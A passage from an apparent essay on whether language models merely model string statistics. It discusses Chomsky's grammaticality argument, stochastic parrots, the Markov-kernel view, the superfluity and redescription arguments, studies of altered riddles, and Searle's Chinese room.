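| All four multiplied | 0.0014 | All four multiplied | 0.00002 |

Both strings contain the same words, so the chance of drawing *ideas* from among the nouns, *sleep* from among the verbs and so on is the same for each. Leaving aside how sentences begin, the model assigns the grammatical string 70 times the probability of the other, even though none of the word pairs appeared in its training data.

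Actual models have done better than this. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Fernando Pereira used a statistical model of newspaper text and found the grammatical string 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. According to *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025), most language models also give the grammatical string the higher probability. The paper explains that Chomsky's claim was so easy to refute because he assumed a notion of probability so obviously unsuitable for learning a language that language models have never used it. Chomsky later said that he had meant to represent "a narrowly Humean theory of language acquisition", after the philosopher David Hume, who traced many of our beliefs to the repeated experience of things occurring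 together. His argument works against that theory, but not against models that generalise from one word to another.

Some linguists think language models still miss the point of Chomsky's example. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi presented sentences from ChatGPT that were meant to resemble Chomsky's. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, objects that only one of them contained a possibly nonsensical word pair, *clouds dream*, and that this pair returned over a hundred thousand hits on Google. Every pair in Chomsky's sentence is nonsensical. The reply concludes that ChatGPT resorted to frequency "more than anything". That is a fair description of what the 2023 model produced, but writing such a sentence is a different task from telling a grammatical string from a jumble, and a model might do the second well and still favour familiar pairs when it writes.

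### Improbable and ungrammatical

A subtler objection, made by critics such as Roni Katzir, is that the difference between an unlikely string and an ungrammatical one is "entirely foreign" to language models. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model gives every string a probability above zero, even an ungrammatical one. Some theories of grammar would give ungrammatical strings zero probability.

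*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) replies that a string's probability depends on two things we do not observe directly, its message and whether it is grammatical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one sentence in a thousand conveys that the cat is hungry, one in a billion conveys that the newt is litigious, and writers choose the wrong verb form once in a thousand times. Then *the cat are hungry* has a probability of one in a million and *the newt is litigious* has a probability of about one in a billion, so the ungrammatical sentence is about a thousand times as probable as the grammatical one. But if we keep the message fixed and compare *the newt is litigious* with *the newt are litigious*, the grammatical version is 999 times as probable. Raw probability is therefore a poor measure of grammaticality, but comparing strings with the same message can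 still show what a model has learned about grammar.

Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is less reliable. A model trained on text that never used the word "grammatical" could have the same knowledge of sentence structure but be unable to answer. Murphy and colleagues asked models whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical if *glart* can mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. Many fluent English speakers would fail this question, and a single prompt is little evidence either way.

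### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald believe that many linguists' objections to language models repeat Chomsky's argument against a target it doesn't fit. They call this pattern of reasoning the String Statistics Strawman, and it has four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences on the basis of structure.
2. Language models, like the old word-sequence models, are statistical models that learn from surface string statistics.
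3. Linguists have known since 1957 that surface string statistics are not enough to characterise language in this sense.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

The second step is about what a model learns from, but the third is about what a learner would need to end up with, so the conclusion follows only if a system trained on strings can represent nothing but strings. Futrell and Mahowald point out that children learn to speak from sounds, and nobody infers that they learn only acoustics.

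In a commentary on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, Bolhuis and co-authors call language models "useless for linguistics". They describe the models as probabilistic and in need of a "vast amount of data" to analyse "externalized strings of words". They think this probabilistic nature contrasts completely with human language, which depends on a system in the mind that "recursively generates hierarchical thought structures". Futrell and Mahowald answer that the whole description could be true and the conclusion still false, because a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical.

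A grammar with two rules shows that a statistical system can also have grammatical structure. In this grammar, a sentence is either *it rains*, with probability 0.8, or *if* + sentence + *then* + sentence, with probability 0.2. The probability of *if it rains then it rains* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128. Replacing the first *it rains* with another *if it rains then it rains* gives a longer string with a probability of about 0.02. The grammar gives every string a probability, and it also nests sentences inside sentences and supplies a *then* for every *if*.

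Experiments can test whether a trained network has learned anything of this sort, and the results have varied with the training. To turn the statement *the dog that can swim will bark* into a question, English speakers move the *will* of the main clause to the front to form *will the dog that can swim bark?* A rule based on word order alone would move the first auxiliary verb, *can*, and produce nonsense. Simple sentences have only one auxiliary to move, so they fit both rules. In a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, neural networks of an older type learned the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned the rule based on structure. The critics' suspicion was right about the earlier networks, but the later result refutes it as a claim about every system that learns from strings.

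Bolhuis and co-authors may have a better case on a narrower point. A model that needs far more words than a child hears might master English and still be a poor theory of how children learn it. Futrell and Mahowald agree that language models do not replace linguistic theory and sometimes compute the wrong sentence structures. But whether a model is useful to linguistics is a separate question from whether it has linguistic ability.

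*Language Models Model Language* (2025) disagrees with Chomsky and accepts the statistical description. It follows the linguist Mańczak, who held that language is the totality of texts and that frequency organises it. On this view, a system that captures the patterns of texts has captured language, and models are imperfect "because they *only* model language". This answers the objection, but frequency by itself cannot separate Chomsky's two strings, so the view must also explain how a learner generalises from existing texts to new ones. Accepting the view also means conceding to the critics that a system might master language and little else.

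### Too many sequences to store

Counting possible sequences gives an estimate of how far a model must go beyond the strings in its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, different five-token sequences. That is about 300 billion sequences for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model, so the model cannot store a separate entry for every one. The training text could not supply every entry either, since ten trillion tokens contain at most ten trillion five-token sequences, or about one in 30 billion of those possible.

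Most of the sequences are gibberish, and a model could simply give each of them a tiny probability. That isn't enough for longer passages, because even the ordinary ones are too numerous to memorise. At five bits a word, the low estimate Shieber used in his calculation about memorising machines, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, ordinary passages of a hundred words. A model that makes sensible predictions in passages like these has to generalise somehow.

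A statistical model needn't generalise well. A table of word pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion entries, which is fewer than the number of parameters in many language models. Multiplying entries gives a probability for each of the 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, nearly all of which do not appear in its training text. The results can be dreadful. The table for the nine-word text accepts *the dog saw the dog saw the dog saw the cat*, because each pair of neighbouring words occurs somewhere in the text.

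The calculation bears on the strongest recent statement of the claim about surface correlations, Roitblat's *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*. Roitblat compares language models to twentieth-century behaviourist psychology, which explained what people say as learned responses to stimuli. In a language model, Roitblat argues, co-occurrence between tokens "is the only relation that is represented", and each association between a context and a token "has to be learned independently". The second claim cannot be literally true of a model that copes with new passages, because there are far too many contexts to learn separately. Roitblat does allow that a model compresses what it learns and so treats similar contexts alike. Roitblat is right if the model treats contexts as similar because they contain the same words. But if it does so because they describe the same state of affairs, as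 when two lists of Othello moves lead to the same board, the model represents something besides co-occurrence.

Roitblat also says that a model stores a single number about each token, its probability. The model does output probabilities, but inside the network it represents tokens as vectors. Roitblat's more serious point is that a statement can be true or false no matter how often its words occur together, so nobody could work out truth from co-occurrence alone. This is correct, and it makes the claim about surface correlations testable. If the claim is right, a model should do badly where the usual associations lead to the wrong answer.

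Roitblat lists reasoning about imaginary cases among the requirements for intelligence, and a reader of the essay tested this on Gemini Flash, a Google model. The reader asked whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name for the moon in a lunar eclipse if human blood were blue and air scattered long wavelengths of light the most instead of short ones. Air would then remove the red light and let the blue through, so the moon would look blue, like the blood. The model answered yes, and the reader judged its long explanation correct. Nearly every text about blood moons associates them with red, which doesn't help answer this question. A single yes-or-no question is weak evidence, but hundreds of new ones like it, with the explanations also marked, would be a proper test.

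### The stochastic parrot

The best-known version of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. Much of the paper is about harm, such as the prejudices that models pick up from the web and the spread of fluent text that nobody is accountable for.

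The paper contrasts older models, which usually predicted a word from the five or fewer before it, with newer ones whose text seems coherent over whole paragraphs, so it does not treat the newer models as word-pair tables. It attributes this apparent coherence to the reader, who is used to finding an intention behind any piece of language.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had two reasons for denying that the models understood anything. The first was that when researchers removed accidental clues from the questions in tests of language understanding, they found that models had been relying on those clues. This was good evidence about those models and those tests, but each new model has to be tested again. The second was that a language pairs forms with meanings, and the training data contain only forms, so the models have no access to meaning. This argument would apply to any model trained on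 text alone, however well it did on any test.

Taken literally, the description of a language model as stitching together observed sequences is a claim about surface correlations, and the evidence of internal structure in trained networks counts against it. The same passage also denies that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or an idea of what the reader is thinking. The denial of communicative intent is separate from the claim about string statistics, because a system could solve hard problems and still have nothing it wants to tell anyone.

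Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, emphasises this side of the passage in a sentence-by-sentence reading. He takes a stochastic parrot to be roughly a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. He grants that the training data include people sharing their thoughts with listeners, which the passage seems to deny, but replies that the text preserves the form of such exchanges and not the intent behind them. He finds the part about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. He also reads the sentence about a model of the world as a claim about what the text is based on, not about everything the system contains, so finding a representation of the board inside an Othello model wouldn't directly refute it. This reading makes the phrase easier to defend but less useful for understanding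 what a model can do.

Two of the original authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Bender published a set of "frequently unasked questions" about stochastic parrots, and Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell) published a post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". The title corrects a common misquotation. The 2021 paper applied the phrase to language models, but people now often apply it to AI as a whole, and Bender has pointed out that "AI" also covers programs that predict protein shapes or choose chess moves. A footnote in the 2021 paper discusses language models inside larger systems that steer their output towards a style or topic, and denies that such steering amounts to communicative intent. It suggests distinguishing steering from communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the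 output.

Accountability matters, but it can't determine whether a system is intelligent, since a company could accept legal responsibility for a word-pair table and a brilliant liar may escape all responsibility for what he says. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also want to keep the parrot metaphor, provided people use it with "mechanistic precision". They think the dispute should be about "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost" rather than whether language models work. To judge whether a model is intelligent, we need to know what kind of working is happening, and calling the model a "parrot" doesn't explain that.

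### Models as Markov kernels

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the sceptical view mathematically. A Markov kernel is a function that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model is a Markov kernel because it takes a context x of at most L tokens and returns a probability κ(y | x) for each possible next token y. Højer argues that what looks like reasoning in the output reflects regularities in this function, which the model learned from its data. Højer also argues that researchers should call this apparent reasoning "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

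Højer proposes two measurements. The first is how much a model's predictions change when somebody rewords the input without altering its logic. If the model gives *yes* a probability of 0.9 before the rewording and 0.7 after it, and *no* the remainder each time, the two distributions are 0.2 apart. The second is how far the model falls short of certainty when a conclusion follows logically. If a model is told that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, and it assigns a probability of 0.97 to *off*, it falls short by 0.03. A perfect reasoner would score zero on both measurements. Højer argues that next-token training does not guarantee low scores, and cites studies in which models violate logical consistency.

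The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to test models rather than assume that they are logical. But neither the lack of a guarantee nor the description of models as kernels shows that they never reason. A program that works out the answer to a problem by strict logical rules is also a Markov kernel, one that gives a single output a probability of 1. The kernel specifies the probability of each output for a given input, but not how the system produces that output. Højer contrasts statistical regularities with "explicit logical mechanisms", but either could produce a kernel.

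"Markov" may also suggest something much simpler than a language model. A Markov process has no memory beyond its current state, which is one word in a word-pair table but the whole context in a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible states, so the kernel exists only through the network's computation. Højer accepts that this computation gives the kernel a structure that a simple table lacks, and asks whether the added complexity should change how we think of it.

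Chomsky argued that no Markov model, whatever its probabilities, can generate all the sentences of English and only those. English allows clauses inside clauses without limit, and a process with a finite number of states can keep track of only so many unfinished ones. A language model with a limited context also has a finite number of states, but so does any computer with a finite memory, and people lose track after a few clauses too. The argument concerns a perfect grammar, and a system without one could still handle every sentence that anybody is likely to write.

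Højer's two measurements are more informative than the label because they turn "it doesn't really reason" into a prediction about how a model will behave when someone rewords a problem or changes its premises. Højer plans to train small networks on artificial data with a known logical structure to find out how the scores depend on that structure. A model that scored close to zero on many unfamiliar problems would still be a Markov kernel, but it would not show the logical failures that Højer cites against calling it a reasoner.

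## Whether a statistical explanation leaves no room for intelligence

Suppose a language model passes new and well-designed tests of some ability. A critic may accept the results and still hold that statistics explain them, so that talk of intelligence adds nothing. This is the superfluity argument:

1. A statistical explanation fully accounts for what the model does.
2. If one explanation fully accounts for a behaviour, intelligence has nothing left to explain.
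3. We have no reason to believe in something that explains nothing.
4. Therefore we have no reason to believe that the model is intelligent.

The third premise is reasonable here because the case for machine intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which supports a hypothesis only if it helps explain the evidence. Even if the argument works, the model might still be intelligent, but we would have no reason to think so.

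Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for arguments of this kind. The statistical explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and it must be the better explanation. The usual explanation of a conjuring trick meets both conditions. If the coin is up the magician's sleeve, it has not vanished, and a hidden coin explains the empty hand better than magic does.

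### Explanations that fit every result

The first premise could refer to either of two explanations. One is that developers trained the model to predict the next token. This cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, because a word-pair table has the same objective and behaves very differently. The other is a complete record of the arithmetic the network performs on a given input. That record determines the output probabilities, but it does so whether the answer is brilliant or stupid.

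Grzankowski and colleagues object that neither explanation predicts much. One of their examples is the Sally–Anne task, a story in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Someone who can keep track of other people's beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. If a model answers correctly because it has this ability, it should also do well on quite different stories about mistaken beliefs. If it only matches the story to similar ones, it should go wrong when a tester changes an important detail, such as making the box transparent so that Sally can see the marble. Next-token training is compatible with either result, so people can cite it to explain whichever one occurs.

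This criticism applies to the bare statement that a model predicts tokens, but more detailed accounts of training can yield testable predictions, such as the one about GPT-4's trouble with improbable sentences.

### One calculator, three descriptions

The second premise assumes that a full explanation at one level leaves nothing to explain at another. Marr's three levels help to show what is wrong with this assumption, and a simple calculator can illustrate them. The calculator works in binary, where the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and eights.

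| Marr's level | Description of the calculator | A question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | It adds numbers | Why does it show 13 after 6 + 7? |
| The procedure | It adds each column and carries a 1 when necessary | Why do longer numbers take more steps? |
| The physical parts | A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0 | Why does it stop when the battery is flat? |

Suppose a calculator adds 6 and 7, which are 110 and 111 in binary. The ones column gives 1. The twos column gives 0 and carries 1, the fours column gives 1 and carries 1, and the last carried 1 goes in the eights column. The result is 1101, which is 8 + 4 + 1, or 13. An engineer could predict this result by following the voltages through the circuit, without mentioning addition. The calculator is still adding, because the changes in voltage are how it adds. The engineer's account would also leave out what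 the calculator has in common with an adding machine made of gears, which has no voltages but gives the same answer.

The matrix multiplications in a language model are comparable to the calculator's voltages. Developers train the model to predict the next token, a task that includes many smaller ones. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that predicting the last word of the argument that Socrates is mortal is a logical one. A model that reasons its way to "mortal" is both reasoning and predicting the next token. But a model might instead have memorised such a famous line, and we cannot tell from the training objective which it did.

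Marr's levels show that several descriptions of a system can be true at once, but not that any particular description is true. For example, "the calculator wants to please its owner" is a false description, even though it is at a higher level than one about voltages.

### From "is" to "is just"

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the mistake in the second premise the redescription fallacy. It consists of arguing that a system cannot have a certain capacity because its operations can be described in less abstract, less flattering terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and it can still produce harmony. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument only if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the capacity. They think a model's design, size, objective and training data often cannot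 provide this evidence, so researchers also have to study the trained model's behavior and internal workings.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book that defends the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue against a similar opponent, whom they call the "just an X" sceptic. One of their examples is the computer scientist Cal Newport, who described ChatGPT's "endless multiplications" in an essay and concluded that it was "more automaton than golem". Cappelen and Dever object that "it is just an X" does not follow from "it is an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he is not just that. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

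These examples are persuasive partly because nobody doubts that the bill is valuable. Cappelen and Dever admit that "just" has more force when we are less sure that the higher-level feature is present, as we are with language models. "Just" can also be accurate when two explanations compete, as when we tell someone who believes in magic that "the coin is just up his sleeve." The examples therefore show that the inference is invalid as it stands, but the sceptic could still add a premise that makes it valid.

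Cappelen and Dever consider one such premise, that the statistical features explain everything the system does. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that it begs the question. If "everything the system does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the system understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that there is no understanding. But the sceptic can also describe the behaviour neutrally. Both sides can agree that the model receives the words "What is the capital of France?" and returns "Paris", and then argue about what explains this. This avoids begging the question, but the sceptic still needs a reason to think that the statistical explanation competes with one that appeals to understanding.

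Some people who describe models in statistical terms are not making this argument. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) complains that readers took his earlier paper as a reductionist attack. He says he was concerned with how people use and misuse words, and that he dislikes claims about what a thing fundamentally is or is not.

### Applying the argument to people

Some philosophers think that explanations at different levels compete. If the firing of nerve cells is enough to make an arm move, the wish to move it seems to play no part in causing the movement. Grzankowski and colleagues report that many philosophers would rather accept that an action can have two sufficient causes than give up the idea that wishes cause actions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something was never responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world".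 Anyone who accepts that explanations compete in this way has to accept it for people as well as machines.

In the parity reply, Gilestro argues that if it is fair to reduce language models to "mere token prediction", it is equally fair to reduce brains to "mere action potentials", the electrical signals that travel along nerve cells. The parallel may go further, because according to some theories in neuroscience, the brain works largely by predicting its sensory input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. These theories are disputed, but even people who accept them still believe that humans think.

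The parity reply shows that the superfluity argument would also rule out human intelligence, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. But the reply is not evidence that language models are intelligent. One could make the same reply for a thermostat, which does not think, by saying that it is just a bending strip of metal and we are just firing nerve cells.

A sceptic can also answer that we have independent grounds for describing people in mental terms. People predicted one another's behaviour from beliefs and wishes for thousands of years before anyone knew what a nerve cell was. If a friend has promised to meet a train at 7.40 and hears that it is running an hour late, we expect her at about 8.40, and we could not predict that from any existing account of her nerve cells. Each of us also knows from experience what it is like to work something out. The sceptic can say that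 we have no comparable grounds for describing a language model in mental terms, since it learned to talk about beliefs from the writing of people who had them.

The sceptic is right to ask for independent support, and a model's behaviour can provide some. Attributing an ability to a model is justified when it predicts new cases better than rival descriptions do. The description "this model can add" predicts its answers to billions of sums that nobody has yet given it, including sums presented in a story or an unfamiliar format. The claim that ELIZA understood its users did not meet this standard, because the program's templates predicted its replies better.

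Grzankowski and colleagues treat people's widespread tendency to credit language models with beliefs and wishes as some initial evidence that the models have them, which later findings can overturn. This evidence is weak, since people have the same tendency with moving shapes and simple programs. A record of successful predictions based on the mental description is much stronger evidence.

### When the lower-level explanation wins

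Suppose a wire breaks in the binary calculator, so that a 1 carried from the twos column never reaches the fours column. The calculator now shows 9 for 6 + 7 and 0 for 3 + 1, but it still shows 7 for 5 + 2. Describing the calculator as adding doesn't predict these errors. The wiring diagram predicts that the sums that need the missing carry, and only those, will come out 4 too small. For those sums, the physical explanation replaces the arithmetical one because it predicts the failures better.

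The altered surgeon riddle is a similar case. In a study reported in 2025 by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, researchers stated outright that the injured boy's father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. A model that works out its answer from the story should answer "father", so "mother" suggests that these models gave the answer that usually goes with the riddle. The same explanation fits the results for a familiar dilemma in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents had consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

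*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mistake with 30 pairs of questions. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine language models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

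| Who answered | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% assumed a trick that was not there. The researchers also tested memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Recall explains both results. The hypothesis that the models think each riddle through does not explain why having memorised the original should make an easier question harder.

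The comparison with people is less informative. The researchers left out answers from the few people who already knew a riddle, but the models had often memorised it. People who know a riddle by heart may make the same mistake as the models. Each person also saw three questions of each kind in one sitting, which could have alerted them that some had no trick, while the models received each question separately. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of the questions right overall and usually didn't give a trick answer when there was no trick.

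Extended reasoning does not reliably stop a model from falling back on a familiar pattern. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the classic rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that their number would stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and returned to the usual pattern of growth.

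Other researchers have found the same mistake in various puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. Leading models of late 2024 and early 2025 solved almost all the originals but did much worse than people on the altered ones. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a variant in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended switching.

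Such collections can exaggerate how often models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used altered puzzles whose writers were told to check that large models got each one wrong, and to start again if the models got it right. These puzzles can show that a type of mistake exists, but not how common it is.

In these cases, the best explanation is that the model recalled a familiar answer. The general claim that it predicts tokens still doesn't explain why it gave that answer, because the claim fits "father" as well as "mother". Recall also explains only the answers to particular questions, as it does when people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark. To show that intelligence is never needed to explain what the models do, a critic would have to explain their successes by recall too, including their solutions to altered riddles and their proofs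 of previously unproved theorems.

### Right answers and reports of feeling

The superfluity argument is much stronger when applied to experience. Suppose a model writes "I feel lonely today". Its training text included many descriptions of feelings, so a model without experiences would be about as likely to write this as a model with them. The sentence therefore hardly changes the odds that the model feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most versions of the argument, agree that in this case training plausibly provides a complete explanation that competes with the explanation that the model feels lonely.

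Suppose a model trained on text full of sums gives the correct ten-digit answer to a new one without a calculator. A model that had learned only what sums look like would write a plausible number that was almost certainly wrong. Even if rough estimates gave it the first and last digits, it would have one chance in 100 million of guessing the other eight. The correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model has some way of adding, even though it was trained on many sums.

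Training a model on sums leads to correct answers on new sums by giving it a way to add, so the ability is part of the explanation, but training on reports of feeling can lead to new reports without producing any feeling. Getting new sums right is also most of what it means to be able to add, whereas people can be in pain without mentioning it and can say they are when they are not.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 illustrates the contrast, though its report was about a method rather than a feeling. The correct sum was evidence of what the model could do, but its description of the school method was mainly evidence of what people write about addition.

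People also learn to talk about feelings from others, but a child typically learns the word "hurt" just after being hurt, which connects the word to the feeling. A language model learns the word from text alone. Developers could make a model's reports more informative by removing every description of inner experience from its training data. If the model still described such experiences, imitation would be a much less plausible explanation, though removing every trace from trillions of tokens would be very hard.

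None of this shows that language models have no experiences, since a report that would be equally likely whether or not a model had them is not evidence against them. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly distinguish mental states that demand little of a system from those that demand a great deal. On one account, a belief is just an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in guiding what the system does, and experiments can look for such a state. Conscious experience demands more, and a critic can consistently ignore what a model says about its feelings while accepting that it can add numbers.

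### The mimicry trap

Gilestro believes that many sceptics hold a position that no evidence could change. They define genuine intelligence so that certain candidates could never qualify, then dismiss whatever those candidates do as imitation. He calls this the mimicry trap. His main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. The book opened with a statement by eighteen prominent Bostonians that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson dismissed her work, and Gilestro takes him to have accepted her technical skill while denying that real imagination lay behind it.

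Gilestro says he is comparing patterns of reasoning, not moral stakes, but the example doesn't fit his definition perfectly. Jefferson wrote that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds more like denying that they were any good than admitting that they were good imitations.

Gilestro offers a checklist of questions for detecting the trap: what evidence would change the sceptics' minds, whether they would apply the same standard to people, and whether they dropped earlier tests once machines had passed them. Sceptics who object to a mechanism also have to explain why it is incompatible with intelligence. Block passes this test because he explained what was wrong with the lookup-table machine. Someone fails it if they say only that a model lacks "real" understanding and cannot describe any behaviour or internal mechanism that would count as having it.

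It is therefore fair to demand a testable difference from people who present their scepticism as a conclusion from evidence. But Gilestro applies this demand too widely. He calls the objection that a model may have seen the answers in training "unfalsifiable by design", then describes researchers who investigated that possibility. Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it produced apparently new solutions to five. They searched the record of the agent's reasoning for signs that it had copied the solutions.

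Gilestro also criticises Loru and others' study of how people and models judge news sources. He reports that the models agreed with expert ratings on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sources, while ordinary people did no better than chance. Loru and others nevertheless described the models' success as a possible "illusion of knowledge". Gilestro is right that this success is evidence that the models can recognise unreliable sources. But critics who cite the study, such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues, name a testable difference, which is whether confidence falls when there is little evidence.

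The same demand applies to people who believe models are intelligent. If they treat every success as evidence of ability and excuse every failure as a slip in performance, no result could count against their view either.

Gilestro also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more things exist than we need to. He argues that if a system behaves in every way as though it understands, then insisting that it lacks real understanding adds an "invisible absence" to the account. But denying that something exists does not add anything, just as someone who denies that a house has ghosts is not supposing that it contains something extra. The razor excludes understanding only if we don't need it to explain the model's behaviour, and whether we need it is the question the superfluity argument began with.

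Gilestro has a better argument if understanding is only a capacity to behave in certain ways, because then anyone who grants the whole capacity but denies the understanding contradicts themselves. But this depends on a definition, and Gilestro judges his opponents' definitions more strictly than his own. He complains that the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines intelligence as requiring the processing of meanings, classifies language models as processing only form, and so concludes without evidence that they are not intelligent. Gilestro himself defines intelligence as flexible success in reaching goals, especially in new situations, so no experiment could show that a system with that kind of success lacked intelligence in his sense. He defends this definition by pointing out that it matches how we judge octopuses and crows, whose brains are very unlike ours. That is a reasonable defense,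 and Floridi is entitled to defend his definition in the same way.

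## Whether learning from text alone rules out understanding

Some critics accept that a language model gives good answers but say it lacks a particular capacity, such as a grasp of what words refer to. They argue that something about the model's training or make-up rules out that capacity, however well the model performs. This exclusion argument is more specific than "it is just statistics", and its most famous version has nothing to do with statistics.

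### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that such programs understood the stories. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and returns answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not know a word of the language.

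The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in much this form:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would come to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argued that a program works only on the form of symbols (syntax), and that syntax alone does not supply meaning (semantics).

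Searle applied his Chinese room argument to every computer simulation of the mind, including ELIZA, whose rules Weizenbaum wrote by hand. To apply it to a language model, we can replace the rule book with a list of parameters and have Searle do the multiplications himself. He would not know what the resulting tokens meant, but he would understand no more if the rules were logical instead of statistical. Someone who relies on the Chinese room is therefore objecting to computation in general, whether or not it uses statistics.

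According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think this would be more like having two minds in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle, whose height and breakfast play no part in producing them. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and that this begs the question. He is right that the reply does not show that anything in the room understands. But his second premise concerns only the man, and his conclusion requires that nothing else in the room understands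 either, so the reply is enough to stop his argument from being a proof.

The robot reply is to put the computer in a machine with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself for understanding. He also imagined the camera sending the man in the room more symbols, without the man knowing where they came from. Training a language model on pictures therefore does not answer Searle, who would treat the pictures as more input. A defender of the robot reply can say that understanding depends on the connection between symbol and hamburger, and that the man need not know about this connection, just as a nerve cell behind the eye need not know what its signals represent.

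Searle allowed that beings without human brains might understand, such as Martians with a different chemistry, and called this an empirical question. He thought a machine would need the brain's "causal powers", but he identified these only as whatever produces understanding, so nobody can test a machine for them. He also accepted that we would find it "irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like us, until we learned that it was running a program. He stipulated that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so his argument does not imply that a language model will ever get anything wrong.

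### The octopus and the bear

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the problem in 1990 as one of symbol grounding. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary will go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching the things the symbols refer to. Bender and Koller applied this idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They object to what the models learn from, not to computation as such.

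They use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and its communicative intent. That intent is what the speaker wants to get across, and it is about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words with a window and with what the speaker wants done to it.

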